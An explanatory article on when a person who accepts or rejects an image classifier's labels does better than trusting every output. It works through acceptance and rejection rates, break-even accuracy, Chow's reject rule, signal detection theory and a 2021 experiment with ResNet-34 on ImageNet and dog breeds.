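# Accepting or rejecting an image classifier's outputs: when a human check beats trusting the network

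## The network, the human check and the rule of trusting everything

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label from a fixed list of classes, such as "lorikeet" or "car wheel". Most classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, which engineers tune on example pictures with known labels. Even a good network is only right most of the time, so its users need a policy for handling mistakes. The simplest policy is to accept every label. A more cautious one is to have a person compare each picture with its label and accept or reject the label. This check can do worse than accepting everything, because a person who catches wrong labels usually rejects some right ones too, and an accurate network produces far more right labels than wrong ones.

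### What the network puts out

For each picture the network computes one raw number per class. A larger number means a better fit between the picture and the class. Raw numbers can take any value, so a last step, the softmax function, turns them into shares that add up to one. It raises *e* to the power of each raw number *z* and divides the result by the sum over all *n* classes:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(n))]

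With three classes and raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The class with the largest share is the network's top-1 label, or simply its output, and that share is the confidence score. When there are many classes, the top-1 label can have a low score. Among a thousand classes the average share is 0.1%, so a class with 20% may be well ahead of all the others.

### One trial

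Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed online participants outputs of this kind. In one example, the 34-layer network ResNet-34 labelled a picture of a bee-eater "lorikeet", a small parrot, with a confidence score of 20%. The researchers had made small, calculated changes to the pixels to fool the network (such pictures are called adversarial images), but networks also confuse similar animals in untouched photographs.

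The participant first read a short dictionary definition of the label and saw three pictures of the same class that the network had classified correctly with a score of at least 90%. Then the test picture appeared with the label and the score, and the participant had to agree or disagree. Some participants also saw a visual explanation of the output. The right answer here was to disagree. Lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack, so a participant who noticed this could reject the label even if they had never heard of a bee-eater before.

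That makes the task easier than naming the bird, since the participant answers one yes-or-no question instead of choosing among a thousand names. But after a participant correctly rejects "lorikeet", a person or another program still has to supply the label "bee-eater". Verdict accuracy, which is how often the decision to accept or reject is right, therefore differs from final-label accuracy, which is how often the whole system's final label is correct.

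### Four results and the rates that follow from them

Every trial of this kind ends in one of four ways. The table gives invented counts for a person who checks 100 outputs.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | Correct accepted: 72 | Correct rejected: 8 | 80 |
| **Output wrong** | Wrong accepted: 8 | Wrong rejected: 12 | 20 |

Base accuracy, *a*, is the share of the network's outputs that are correct, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. It does not depend on the person. The correct-acceptance rate, *h*, is the share of correct outputs that the person accepts, here 72 out of 80, or 0.90. The false-rejection rate is 1 − *h*. The error-rejection rate, *r*, is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects, here 12 out of 20, or 0.60. The person accepts the other 40% of wrong outputs. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong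 outputs that a better check would have rejected. A participant who disagrees with "lorikeet" adds one case to the bottom right cell.

The two rates have different denominators. The person in the table rejects eight correct outputs and accepts eight wrong ones, which is a tenth of the correct outputs but two fifths of the wrong ones. Verdict accuracy is the share of all outputs on which the person decided correctly, which is 72 plus 12 out of 100, or 84%.

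Base accuracy depends on both the network and the pictures it classifies; the same network can do well on furniture and badly on terriers. Research on human checks repeatedly uses three image sets. ImageNet holds about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, which range from animals and plants to everyday objects. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) holds photographs of 200 bird species. Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet, covers 120 breeds, many of which look very similar to non-experts.

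### Three policies

The trust-all rule accepts every output. It takes no effort to apply, and its verdict accuracy and final-label accuracy both equal the network's base accuracy, which is 80% in the invented example. The human filter, the person in the table, does better than the rule, with 84% of verdicts right. With the same *h* and *r*, this person would do worse than the rule if the network's base accuracy were above a certain break-even point.

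There is also a purely mechanical policy, the confidence threshold: accept an output if its confidence score reaches some value T, and reject it otherwise. To choose T, Nguyen and colleagues tried every value from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 on a large set of pictures with known labels and kept the value with the most right verdicts. For ImageNet this was 0.55. A filter with that setting rejects "lorikeet" at 20% without anybody looking at the bird. (Their paper gives this filter the name "AI-only", which is easy to mistake for the trust-all rule.)

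Each threshold has its own *h* and *r*. As T rises, the filter catches more errors but also rejects more correct labels. At T = 0 it accepts everything, which is the trust-all rule, so the best threshold cannot score below that rule on the pictures used to choose it. It may do so on new pictures that differ from them.

If the comparison leaves out this mechanical policy, people can easily get credit for a gain that is not theirs. Participants in the lorikeet trial could see the 20% confidence score. Suppose one of them never looked at the pictures and rejected every output with a score below 50%. On a suitable set of pictures, this participant would beat the trust-all rule. The experiment would then seem to have shown the value of human judgement, even though the participant added nothing to the confidence score and one line of code would have given the same verdicts.

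Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this thought into a statistical test. Let X stand for what the machine's prediction already contains, Y for the truth, and Ŷ for the person's judgement. The person adds nothing if Y and Ŷ are independent given X, which means that someone who already knows X cannot improve a guess about Y by learning Ŷ as well. In the accept-or-reject task, X would be the confidence score, Y whether the output is correct, and Ŷ the person's verdict. The test then works as follows:

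1. Find pairs of cases with the same, or nearly the same, X.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human judgements.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and see how often the shuffled judgements fit the truth as well as the real ones did.

If a person only reads the score, swapping verdicts makes no difference on average, because any two outputs at 20% were equally likely to be rejected. If the person has examined the birds, their actual verdicts should fit better than nearly all the shuffled ones.

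The test does not require the person to be more accurate than the machine. Alur and colleagues applied it to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The physicians' decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes a related approach and estimates how much a visible cue, such as a flickering face, could improve decisions that people or an AI system had already made.

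The analogy with physicians is imperfect, because a physician can learn things from talking to the patient that the risk score can't use. A person checking a photograph sees only the picture the network has already processed. The person can therefore add something only by reading the picture differently, using general knowledge about birds, dogs or pots. That may well be enough to improve on the network, but it isn't guaranteed.

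### Calibrated scores and calibrated people

The word "calibration" has two senses in this field. For a network, it describes the confidence scores, which are calibrated if about 70% of the outputs with a score of 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. Softmax does not guarantee this. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains that softmax results obey the axioms of probability but may be far from the observed frequencies. In the paper's example, a vehicle-detection network produced scores too close to zero and one.

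The expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch. To compute it, researchers sort the outputs into bins by confidence score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct outputs in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of outputs in its bin. Many studies have found classifiers overconfident, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), but more recent networks seem to be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports this tendency on ImageNet and no sign that accuracy and calibration improve together. ConvNeXt, with 86.2% accuracy, had a calibration error of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy had an error of 0.038.

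A confidence threshold can work even when the scores are badly calibrated, as long as correct outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones. Whoever sets the threshold T can adjust it for scores that are consistently too high or too low. But a person who takes a badly calibrated "20%" at face value will misjudge the probability.

Trust calibration, by contrast, describes the person's behaviour. It is how closely a person's readiness to accept outputs matches how often those outputs are right. The idea comes from research on operators of industrial automation, who had to decide when to rely on their equipment. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of court rules on AI, uses the definition from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), where calibration is "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities".

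That definition is about trust, which is an attitude. Reliance is an act, in this case accepting the output. The two often go together, but a participant might distrust the network and still accept "lorikeet" out of haste. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

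Even so, several recent measures of trust calibration start from the attitude. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 outputs from a skin-lesion classifier. For each output, participants rated their trust in it and its trustworthiness, and estimated how accurate it was. The researchers then measured how far these judgements were from the classifier's actual performance on the cases each participant saw. One difficulty was that participants hardly distinguished between the three questions. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, a test system for chatbots, instead estimate human trust by combining ratings with a record of which outputs the user accepted. They subtract an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from this figure. If the result is above a set threshold, they count it as over-trust, and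 if it is equally far below zero, they count it as under-trust.

However, a gap between two averages can be zero even when the checker is useless. Suppose a person accepts, at random, 80% of the outputs of the network with a base accuracy of 80%. The person's acceptance rate matches the network's accuracy exactly, but *h* is 0.8 and *r* is only 0.2. Out of 100 outputs, the person rightly accepts 64 and rightly rejects 4, for a total of 68 right verdicts, twelve fewer than the trust-all rule would give. The match has to hold output by output, and a researcher needs both rates to check that. Williams names the same two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

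Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, rearranges the pair into a measure of skill and a measure of habit. Sensitivity, d′, is the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, and the criterion, c, reflects how much evidence the person wants before accepting:

d′ = z(h) − z(1 − r)
c = −½ [z(h) + z(1 − r)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The random accepter has a d′ of zero at any rate of acceptance, and the person in the table has a d′ of about 1.5. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this split to people who work with AI recommendations, because a change in how readily someone accepts them can otherwise be mistaken for a change in skill.

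Studies also differ in which cases they count, so their figures are not interchangeable. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) consider only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, and measure how often people then adopt correct and incorrect advice. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis define reliance similarly, which requires the person to answer before seeing the advice. Participants in the lorikeet trial gave no first answer, so the rates *h* and *r* cover every output, including the easy ones, and cannot separate a participant who recognised the bird from one who went along with the label.

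Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept trust calibration for well-defined problems but object to applying it to open-ended decisions, where nobody can say for certain which recommendation was correct. Accepting or rejecting a label is a very well-defined problem, since every picture in ImageNet, CUB and Stanford Dogs has a reference label, although some of the ImageNet labels are open to dispute.

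## The arithmetic of when a check helps

A little algebra shows when a human filter beats the trust-all rule. For a network with base accuracy *a* and a person with correct-acceptance rate *h* and error-rejection rate *r*,

verdict accuracy = a·h + (1 − a)·r

The trust-all rule scores *a*. Subtracting this from the person's score gives

gain = (1 − a)·r − a·(1 − h)

This is the share of outputs that are caught errors minus the share that are false rejections. It is positive if

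r / (1 − h) > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is correct, for example 4 to 1 at a base accuracy of 0.80. The left-hand side is how many times likelier the person is to reject a wrong output than a correct one. Solving for *a* gives the point at which the human filter and the trust-all rule tie:

break-even accuracy = r / (r + 1 − h)

The person in the invented table, with *h* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.60, has a break-even accuracy of 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. At a base accuracy of 80%, this person's check gained four percentage points over the trust-all rule. At 90%, the same rates give 87% correct verdicts, which is three points worse than trusting every output.

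At the break-even point, a rejected output is as likely to be right as wrong. Above it, most rejections are mistakes, and a manager who saw only the verdicts would do best to ignore them.

If a person catches 60% of errors, the highest false-rejection rate that still lets the check match the trust-all rule is 0.6·(1 − a)/a:

| Base accuracy | Odds that an output is correct | Highest tolerable false-rejection rate |
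|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 6.7% |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 0.6% |

When the network is 99% accurate, the person can wrongly reject at most about one in 165 correct outputs before doing worse than trusting the network. Catching more errors doesn't raise this limit much. Someone who caught every error could still reject only 1% of the correct outputs.

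These figures hold *h* and *r* fixed while the network improves. In practice both rates may change, since people may treat a better network differently and its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### What happens after a rejection

Verdict accuracy counts it as a success when a person rejects the label "lorikeet" for a photo of a bee-eater, even though nobody has yet supplied the right label. Whether it should count depends on what the user does with rejected outputs. The following example uses a base accuracy of 80%, with *h* = 0.86 and *r* = 0.61, which are close to rates from the 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Out of 1,000 outputs, the person accepts 688 correct and 78 wrong ones, and rejects 112 correct and 122 wrong ones. That makes 810 right verdicts, or 81.0%, which is one percentage point better than trusting every output.

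A user who needs reliable captions, but not one for every picture, might simply discard the outputs that the person rejects. That leaves 766 of the 1,000 outputs, and 89.8% of those are right. The check looks far better by this measure, although nearly half of the discarded labels were correct. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) call the share of outputs that a filter keeps "coverage" and the average loss on those outputs "selective risk". Here coverage is 76.6% and, if every error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is 0.102.

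Discarding the outputs a person rejects makes the remaining labels more accurate whenever *h* is greater than 1 − *r*, that is, whenever the person is more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one. This condition does not depend on the network's base accuracy. With a network that is right 99% of the time, the same person would cut the error rate among the remaining labels from 1% to a little under 0.5%, but would discard about 14% of all outputs, nearly all of them correct. A fair test would therefore compare the errors left after the person's check with those left by a confidence threshold that keeps the same share of outputs.

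The check looks much worse if every picture needs a label and the person has to replace each label they reject. In the harshest case, every false rejection ends in a wrong label. The person then starts with 688 right labels and needs another 112 to match the 800 of the trust-all rule. These can only come from the 122 caught errors, so the person must name the right class for about 92% of them. That is hard with 120 dog breeds and harder with a thousand classes. This case may be too harsh, since someone who looks through the alternatives may come back to the network's label. If this happens for half of the false rejections, the person needs the right class for only about 46% of the caught errors.

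A rejected answer can also go back to the machine for another attempt. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested this with language models both answering and reviewing. A model that reviewed its own work detected more errors than any other reviewer, but accuracy did not rise significantly. The self-reviewing model needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, while a reviewer from a different model family needed 2.3. It also rejected 18 correct answers. On revision, it gave the same correct answer in 15 of these cases and a wrong one in the other three. If it had changed its answer in all 18 cases, accuracy would have fallen below the level without review. The reviewers were AI models, but the same subtraction applies to human reviewers, and here a high *r* did not make up for the false rejections.

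### What errors and checks cost

So far an accepted error and a false rejection have counted equally, and looking at the picture has been free. Let an accepted error cost *M*, a false rejection *F*, and the check itself *k* for each output. Checking everything then pays if

(1 − a)·r·M > a·(1 − h)·F + k

and the break-even accuracy becomes

(r·M − k) / (r·M + (1 − h)·F)

For the person with *h* = 0.86 and *r* = 0.61, the break-even accuracy is 81% if both kinds of error cost the same and the check is free. It rises to almost 98% if an accepted error costs ten times as much as a false rejection. If the network's accuracy is between these two figures, someone with these rates should check its outputs when screening mushrooms for poisonous species but not when sorting holiday photographs. Any cost of the check itself lowers the break-even accuracy. At a base accuracy of 80% with equal error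 costs, checking gives this person one more correct verdict per hundred outputs, so it is worthwhile only if each check costs less than a hundredth as much as an error.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar condition for software that reads figures from invoices and bank statements. Review has a lower expected cost than immediate acceptance only if the probability that a figure is correct is below

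1 − (error rate after review) − (cost of review / cost of an error)

Suppose a wrong amount costs $100, a review costs $2, and 3% of reviewed figures end up wrong. Review then saves money only when a figure is less than 95% likely to be right. The 3% includes figures that were correct until the reviewer changed them, which Lonkar wants evaluators to record separately.

When errors are rare, the time spent searching for them can outweigh the harm they do. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who looks for a defect in a draft written by AI. In one worked case, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that rate, a worker who knows the true error rate and checks for the best length of time lets defects through in the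 same 0.85% of drafts, however high the error rate is. The worker therefore catches about 92% of defects when 10% of drafts are defective, but only 15% when 1% are, so *r* would vary with the error rate even for a worker who checks optimally.

In Lijo's model, the worker can miss a defect but can't spoil a sound draft. This assumption matters for Lijo's advice to err on the side of suspicion. Underestimating the AI's error rate tenfold causes nearly five times as much loss as overestimating it tenfold, as long as the worker still does some checking in both cases. For a person who checks labels, suspicion causes a further loss because it leads them to reject correct outputs. With a very accurate network, this can easily be the larger loss.

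All these conditions are relatives of a rule from the early days of machine reading. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions in order to find the best possible system for recognising characters. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), presented the optimum rejection rule in general form. Let an error cost 1 and a rejection cost *t*. Accepting an output that has probability *p* of being right costs 1 − *p* on average, so the machine should accept it only if

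p > 1 − t

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, which means accepting outputs with a probability above 0.8. Outputs at 0.88 and 0.96 are treated the same, because the rule depends only on whether the probability is above 0.8.

Verdict accuracy is a version of the same problem in which a rejection counts as an error only if the output was right. Accepting is then wrong with probability 1 − *p* and rejecting with probability *p*, so accepting is better when *p* is above one half. If M and F are unequal, as above, the threshold is M/(M + F), or 91% if an accepted error is ten times as bad as a false rejection.

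If a rejected case goes to a person, the decision to reject must account for that person's mistakes. Lonkar's condition is then Chow's rule with *t* equal to the error rate after review plus the relative cost of the review. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) ignores the cost of the person's time, so its rule is to hand the case over if the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about it. Because people tire or improve, the paper lets the person's probability of being right change over time.

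Many users can't measure rejections and errors in the same units. Franc and colleagues show that these users can instead set a maximum selective risk and accept as many outputs as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the selective risk. Both approaches accept outputs whose expected loss is below a cut-off, as Chow's rule does, and differ from it only in how they choose the cut-off.

### The ability to tell and the readiness to reject

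Chow's rule requires a probability for every output. A person who looks at a bird has only a vaguer impression of how well the label fits, and has to decide how well it must fit before accepting it. Signal detection theory assumes that impressions of correct and wrong outputs form two overlapping normal curves with the same spread. The distance between the curves is *d′*, and *c* is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them.

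Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows how a plain percentage can mix up how well people tell old from new with how readily they say "old". Two people take a memory test with 25 faces they have seen and 25 new ones. One recognises 84% of the old faces and correctly calls 84% of the new ones new, scoring 84% overall. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but correctly calls only half of the new ones new, scoring 74% overall. Both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good, but the second person says "old" more readily.

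Wixted's test has equal numbers of old and new faces. Suppose the same two people, with the same rates, instead check labels from a network that is right 95% of the time. The even-handed person still gets 84% of verdicts right, but the person who readily says yes now gets 95.6%, slightly better than the 95% from trusting every label. Someone choosing a checker by a test in which half the labels are wrong would therefore have picked the wrong person for this job.

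The more exact rates behind the earlier example are *h* = 0.856 and *r* = 0.608. They give a d′ of about 1.34 and a criterion of about −0.39, so this person already leans towards accepting. But a good network calls for a much stronger lean. The cut-off with the most right verdicts is

c* = −ln[a / (1 − a)] / d′

The formula comes from comparing two quantities at each level of impression, the number of correct outputs that give that impression and the number of wrong ones. The best cut-off is where they are equal. For a d′ of 1.34, it gives these results:

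| Base accuracy (trust-all rule) | Person's actual cut-off | Best possible cut-off | Errors caught at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 75% |
| 80% | 80.6% | 83.6% | 36% |
| 90% | 83.1% | 90.7% | 16% |
| 95% | 84.4% | 95.1% | 6% |
| 99% | 85.4% | 99.0% | 0.3% |

At a base accuracy of 90%, the person scores almost seven points below the trust-all rule. Someone equally able to tell right labels from wrong ones could have scored 0.7 points above it by rejecting the ideal share of all outputs, which is 2.6%, instead of the 19% this person rejects.

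An ideal cut-off can never do worse than trusting everything, because a low enough cut-off accepts every output and scores exactly *a*. The same conclusion follows from considering each output separately. Suppose that, given the person's impression, the label has probability *p* of being right. The ideal checker accepts if *p* is above one half and otherwise rejects, and so is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. This is never less than *p*, and the average of *p* over all outputs is *a*. So when a check lowers verdict accuracy, the cause is a badly placed cut-off for rejecting, since low ability limits what a person can gain but doesn't by itself cause a loss.

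The possible gain still shrinks quickly as the network improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and the person needs stronger evidence to reject a label. If the network is 90% accurate, an impression must be nine times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones to justify a rejection. At 99%, it must be 99 times as common, and very few wrong labels would give someone with a d′ of 1.34 evidence that strong. Even if this person used the evidence ideally, they would gain less than one right verdict in 100,000 at 99% accuracy, which is too little to detect in an experiment or to be worth paying for.

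According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best cut-off depends on how common the signal is, on d′, and on the ratio of costs to benefits. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best criterion at a base accuracy of 90% is about +0.08, and the person who seemed far too strict is actually a little too lenient. Chow's rule also adjusts for costs. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), reject rules based on the ROC curve, which plots *h* against the share of wrong outputs accepted as the cut-off moves, are equivalent to Chow's in theory even when different mistakes have different costs.

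Psychologists have long used this theory to study people who supervise machines. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to operators who respond to automatic alerts in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extended it to the oversight of AI. They treat an error as the signal and call the criterion, a person's readiness to report errors, response bias. Factors in the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and response bias. They consider inaccurate outputs the straightforward case and spend more effort on unfair ones, where someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

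They also argue that effective oversight depends on reliable error detection. The break-even formula suggests that an accuracy check must also limit false rejections. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that oversight can introduce errors of its own. They list "synergy" as a more demanding aim than error detection, because it requires people to step in when outputs are wrong and to leave good ones alone.

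Berger and colleagues used the account by Langer and colleagues to analyse ten datasets on people who received AI advice, on tasks from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a clear reluctance to accept the AI's answer. The AI was right in well over half of the disagreements, so people would have gained about 3.5 percentage points in overall accuracy by always accepting its answer.

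The right remedy varied by task, however. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so accepting its answers more often would have helped. With book reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%) and were already about as willing to accept its answers as they should have been. They could have improved much only by getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes. A system's design can influence how willing people are to accept its answers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that people keep roughly the threshold they have without AI if a system helps them weigh hypotheses instead of recommending an answer.

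### Shared mistakes and overlapping evidence

A person's d′ depends on which errors the network makes. Animals that a network confuses because they look alike can confuse people as well. If someone accepts 95% of correct labels and rejects 90% of wrong ones, their break-even accuracy is almost 95%. But if they accept the wrong labels on half of the network's errors as often as they accept correct labels, *r*, the share of wrong labels they reject, falls to about 0.48 and break-even accuracy falls to 90%.

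Berger and colleagues found signs of such shared mistakes. When an AI and one person disagreed and the AI was wrong, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer disagreed with the AI only 47% of the time. Some algorithms' errors can also be harder for people to catch than others'. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) used four commercial face-recognition algorithms. Reviewers were less cautious about face pairs that one algorithm had selected, and at one security setting they accepted many more of its false matches.

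Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this problem mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. A worker answers a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of separate cues, such as beak shape or wing colour, some available to the worker and others to the AI. Each adds up its cues into a log-likelihood ratio, ℓ, which is positive if the cues favour "yes" and negative if they favour "no". The capability of each, τ, grows with the number of cues. A worker or AI acting alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x.

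The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. Two traits of the worker decide how they combine the evidence. One is awareness of the overlap. A worker with none treats the AI's opinion as entirely independent, a bias known as correlation neglect. The other is trust, β, which scales the weight that the worker gives to the AI. Complete correlation neglect gives a simple rule, which is to answer "yes" if

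ℓ(worker) + β·ℓ(AI) > 0

Any cue that both of them know then enters the sum twice, and so does the noise in it.

A worker who takes the overlap into account and weights the AI correctly is never less accurate than either source alone, much as an ideal cut-off never loses to the trust-all rule. Such a worker does strictly better than both unless the AI already has all the worker's evidence. For workers with complete correlation neglect, Kong and colleagues find three regimes. In impairment, the worker would do better without the AI. In complementarity, the two together beat either alone. In automation, the AI does better without the worker. The regimes meet at two levels of AI capability, which the model expresses as multiples of the worker's own:

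lower limit = (β + 2λ − 2) / β
upper limit = [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

Below the lower limit there is impairment, and above the upper limit there is automation. If the lower limit comes out at zero or less, impairment does not occur. For a worker who is right 80% of the time alone and gives the AI full weight (β = 1), the formulas translate into these accuracies for the AI:

| Overlap | Worker better alone if the AI's accuracy is | Together better than either | AI better alone if its accuracy is |
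|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | below 97.9% | above 97.9% |
| 50% | never | below 85.8% | above 85.8% |
| 90% | below 77.4% | 77.4% to 80.8% | above 80.8% |

With little overlap, almost any AI helps the worker. At 90% overlap, an AI helps only if it is about as accurate as the worker. A weak AI does little harm in this example, because even at 90% overlap, one that is right 72% of the time lowers the worker's accuracy only from 80% to about 79%.

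Lower trust protects the worker from counting evidence twice. At 90% overlap, halving trust means that impairment ends at an AI accuracy of 74% instead of 77%. But lower trust also wastes what a strong AI could contribute. At 50% overlap, halving trust means that the AI does better alone once its accuracy reaches 84%, instead of 86%.

To test the model, Kong and colleagues used existing data from ChatBench, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, then answered again after seeing a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% alone to 82% after they saw the AI's response. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, which was not significantly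 different from Llama's own 78.7%. Workers gave the AI's responses only about 29% of the weight they should have.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that settled each disagreement by choosing the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule scored 2.6 points higher than the real workers with GPT-4o but 1.4 points lower with Llama. Their explanation for the Llama result is that real workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule didn't take into account.

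The data fit the idea that a stronger AI leaves less for people to add, but they hardly test the effect of overlap. Estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, while the model predicts impairment only above about 86% when trust is as low as these workers'. The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, which the formulas assume, but don't show how aware the workers were of the overlap. Given the average worker's 61% accuracy and the measured trust, the formulas predict that an AI does better alone once its accuracy reaches about 65%. Workers with Llama did better than this predicts, roughly matching the AI's own 79%.

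When a person checks an image classifier, overlap could be much higher than in ChatBench, because the person and the classifier judge the same photograph. In the model, λ is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. If the AI becomes more capable by picking up more cues from the same pool, λ stays the same on average, but the AI picks up more of the worker's cues. Once it has all of them, even a perfectly rational worker can add nothing.

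## The 2021 experiment on everyday objects and dog breeds

The lorikeet trial comes from a 2021 experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues tested whether visual explanations help people judge a network's labels. They reported that people who checked the labels beat a tuned confidence threshold on everyday objects and mostly did worse than it on dog breeds. However, they scored the threshold on a larger and harder set of pictures than they gave the people. On the same pictures, people who saw no explanation matched the threshold on everyday objects, people who saw one beat it by two to four points, and no group beat it on dog breeds.

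### The task and the five displays

All outputs came from ResNet-34, which correctly labels 73.3% of ImageNet's validation images. Stanford Dogs is part of ImageNet, so the researchers could use the same network for both halves of the experiment. They recruited lay participants through Prolific, an online panel, and kept the answers of 161 people for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs.

Each participant did five practice questions with feedback and then judged 40 outputs without feedback. Ten of the 40 were hidden attention checks with obviously right or wrong labels, and only the other 30 counted. The researchers excluded anyone who missed any of the checks on ImageNet or more than two on dogs. The results therefore describe attentive people who had little chance to learn during the test how often the network was right.

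Besides the picture, the label and the confidence score, each participant had one of five displays throughout:

- Confidence only: nothing further.
- GradCAM: a heatmap of the areas that count most towards the label. The method uses a late layer of the network that still records roughly where in the picture each pattern occurs. It weights each pattern by how strongly a change in it would change the label's raw number.
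- Extremal Perturbation: a heatmap from a search for the small part of the picture that gives the label the highest score. The researchers ran the search for 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the pixels and added up the results.
- Salient-object heatmap: a map of the most conspicuous object, made by a separate network that takes no account of ResNet-34. It served as a control, since it contains no information about how the classifier reached its label.
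- Three nearest neighbours: the three training pictures of the predicted class that most resemble the test picture, judged by the network's internal description of each.

The neighbours always come from the class the network named. When it called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbours were three lorikeets, and a participant could see that the colours didn't match. If the network confuses two nearly identical dog breeds, the neighbours look like the test picture and seem to confirm the wrong label. A later version, described in *PCNN* (2023), takes its neighbours from several likely classes. All five groups also saw the three sample pictures before each question, so the neighbour display differed from the confidence display only in how closely its examples resembled the test picture.

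### Easy, medium and hard pictures

Nguyen and colleagues wanted pictures at different levels of difficulty and sorted them by the network's confidence score:

| Bin | Score if the output is correct | Score if the output is wrong | Share of retained ImageNet pictures | Share of retained Dogs pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 or more | below 0.3 | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Medium | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 17.3% | 20.2% |
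| Hard | below 0.3 | 0.8 or more | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The researchers drew 50 correct and 50 wrong outputs from each bin, which makes 300 natural photographs per dataset. This balanced test differs greatly from the natural mix of outputs the network produces, most of which are correct and have high scores.

The bins measure how difficult a picture is for a confidence threshold more than for a person. A picture counts as easy if its confidence score suggests the right verdict and hard if the score suggests the wrong one. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 therefore gives the right verdict on every easy picture and the wrong verdict on every hard one.

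### What people accepted and rejected

On the balanced test of natural photographs, the five groups had these correct-acceptance rates (*h*) and error-rejection rates (*r*):

| Display | ImageNet *h* | ImageNet *r* | Dogs *h* | Dogs *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
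| Salient-object heatmap | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On everyday objects (ImageNet), none of the displays changed the share of errors people caught by more than three percentage points. On dogs, every group accepted more than half of the wrong labels. Without an explanation, *d′* (a measure of how well people told right labels from wrong ones) was about 0.47 on dogs and 1.34 on everyday objects.

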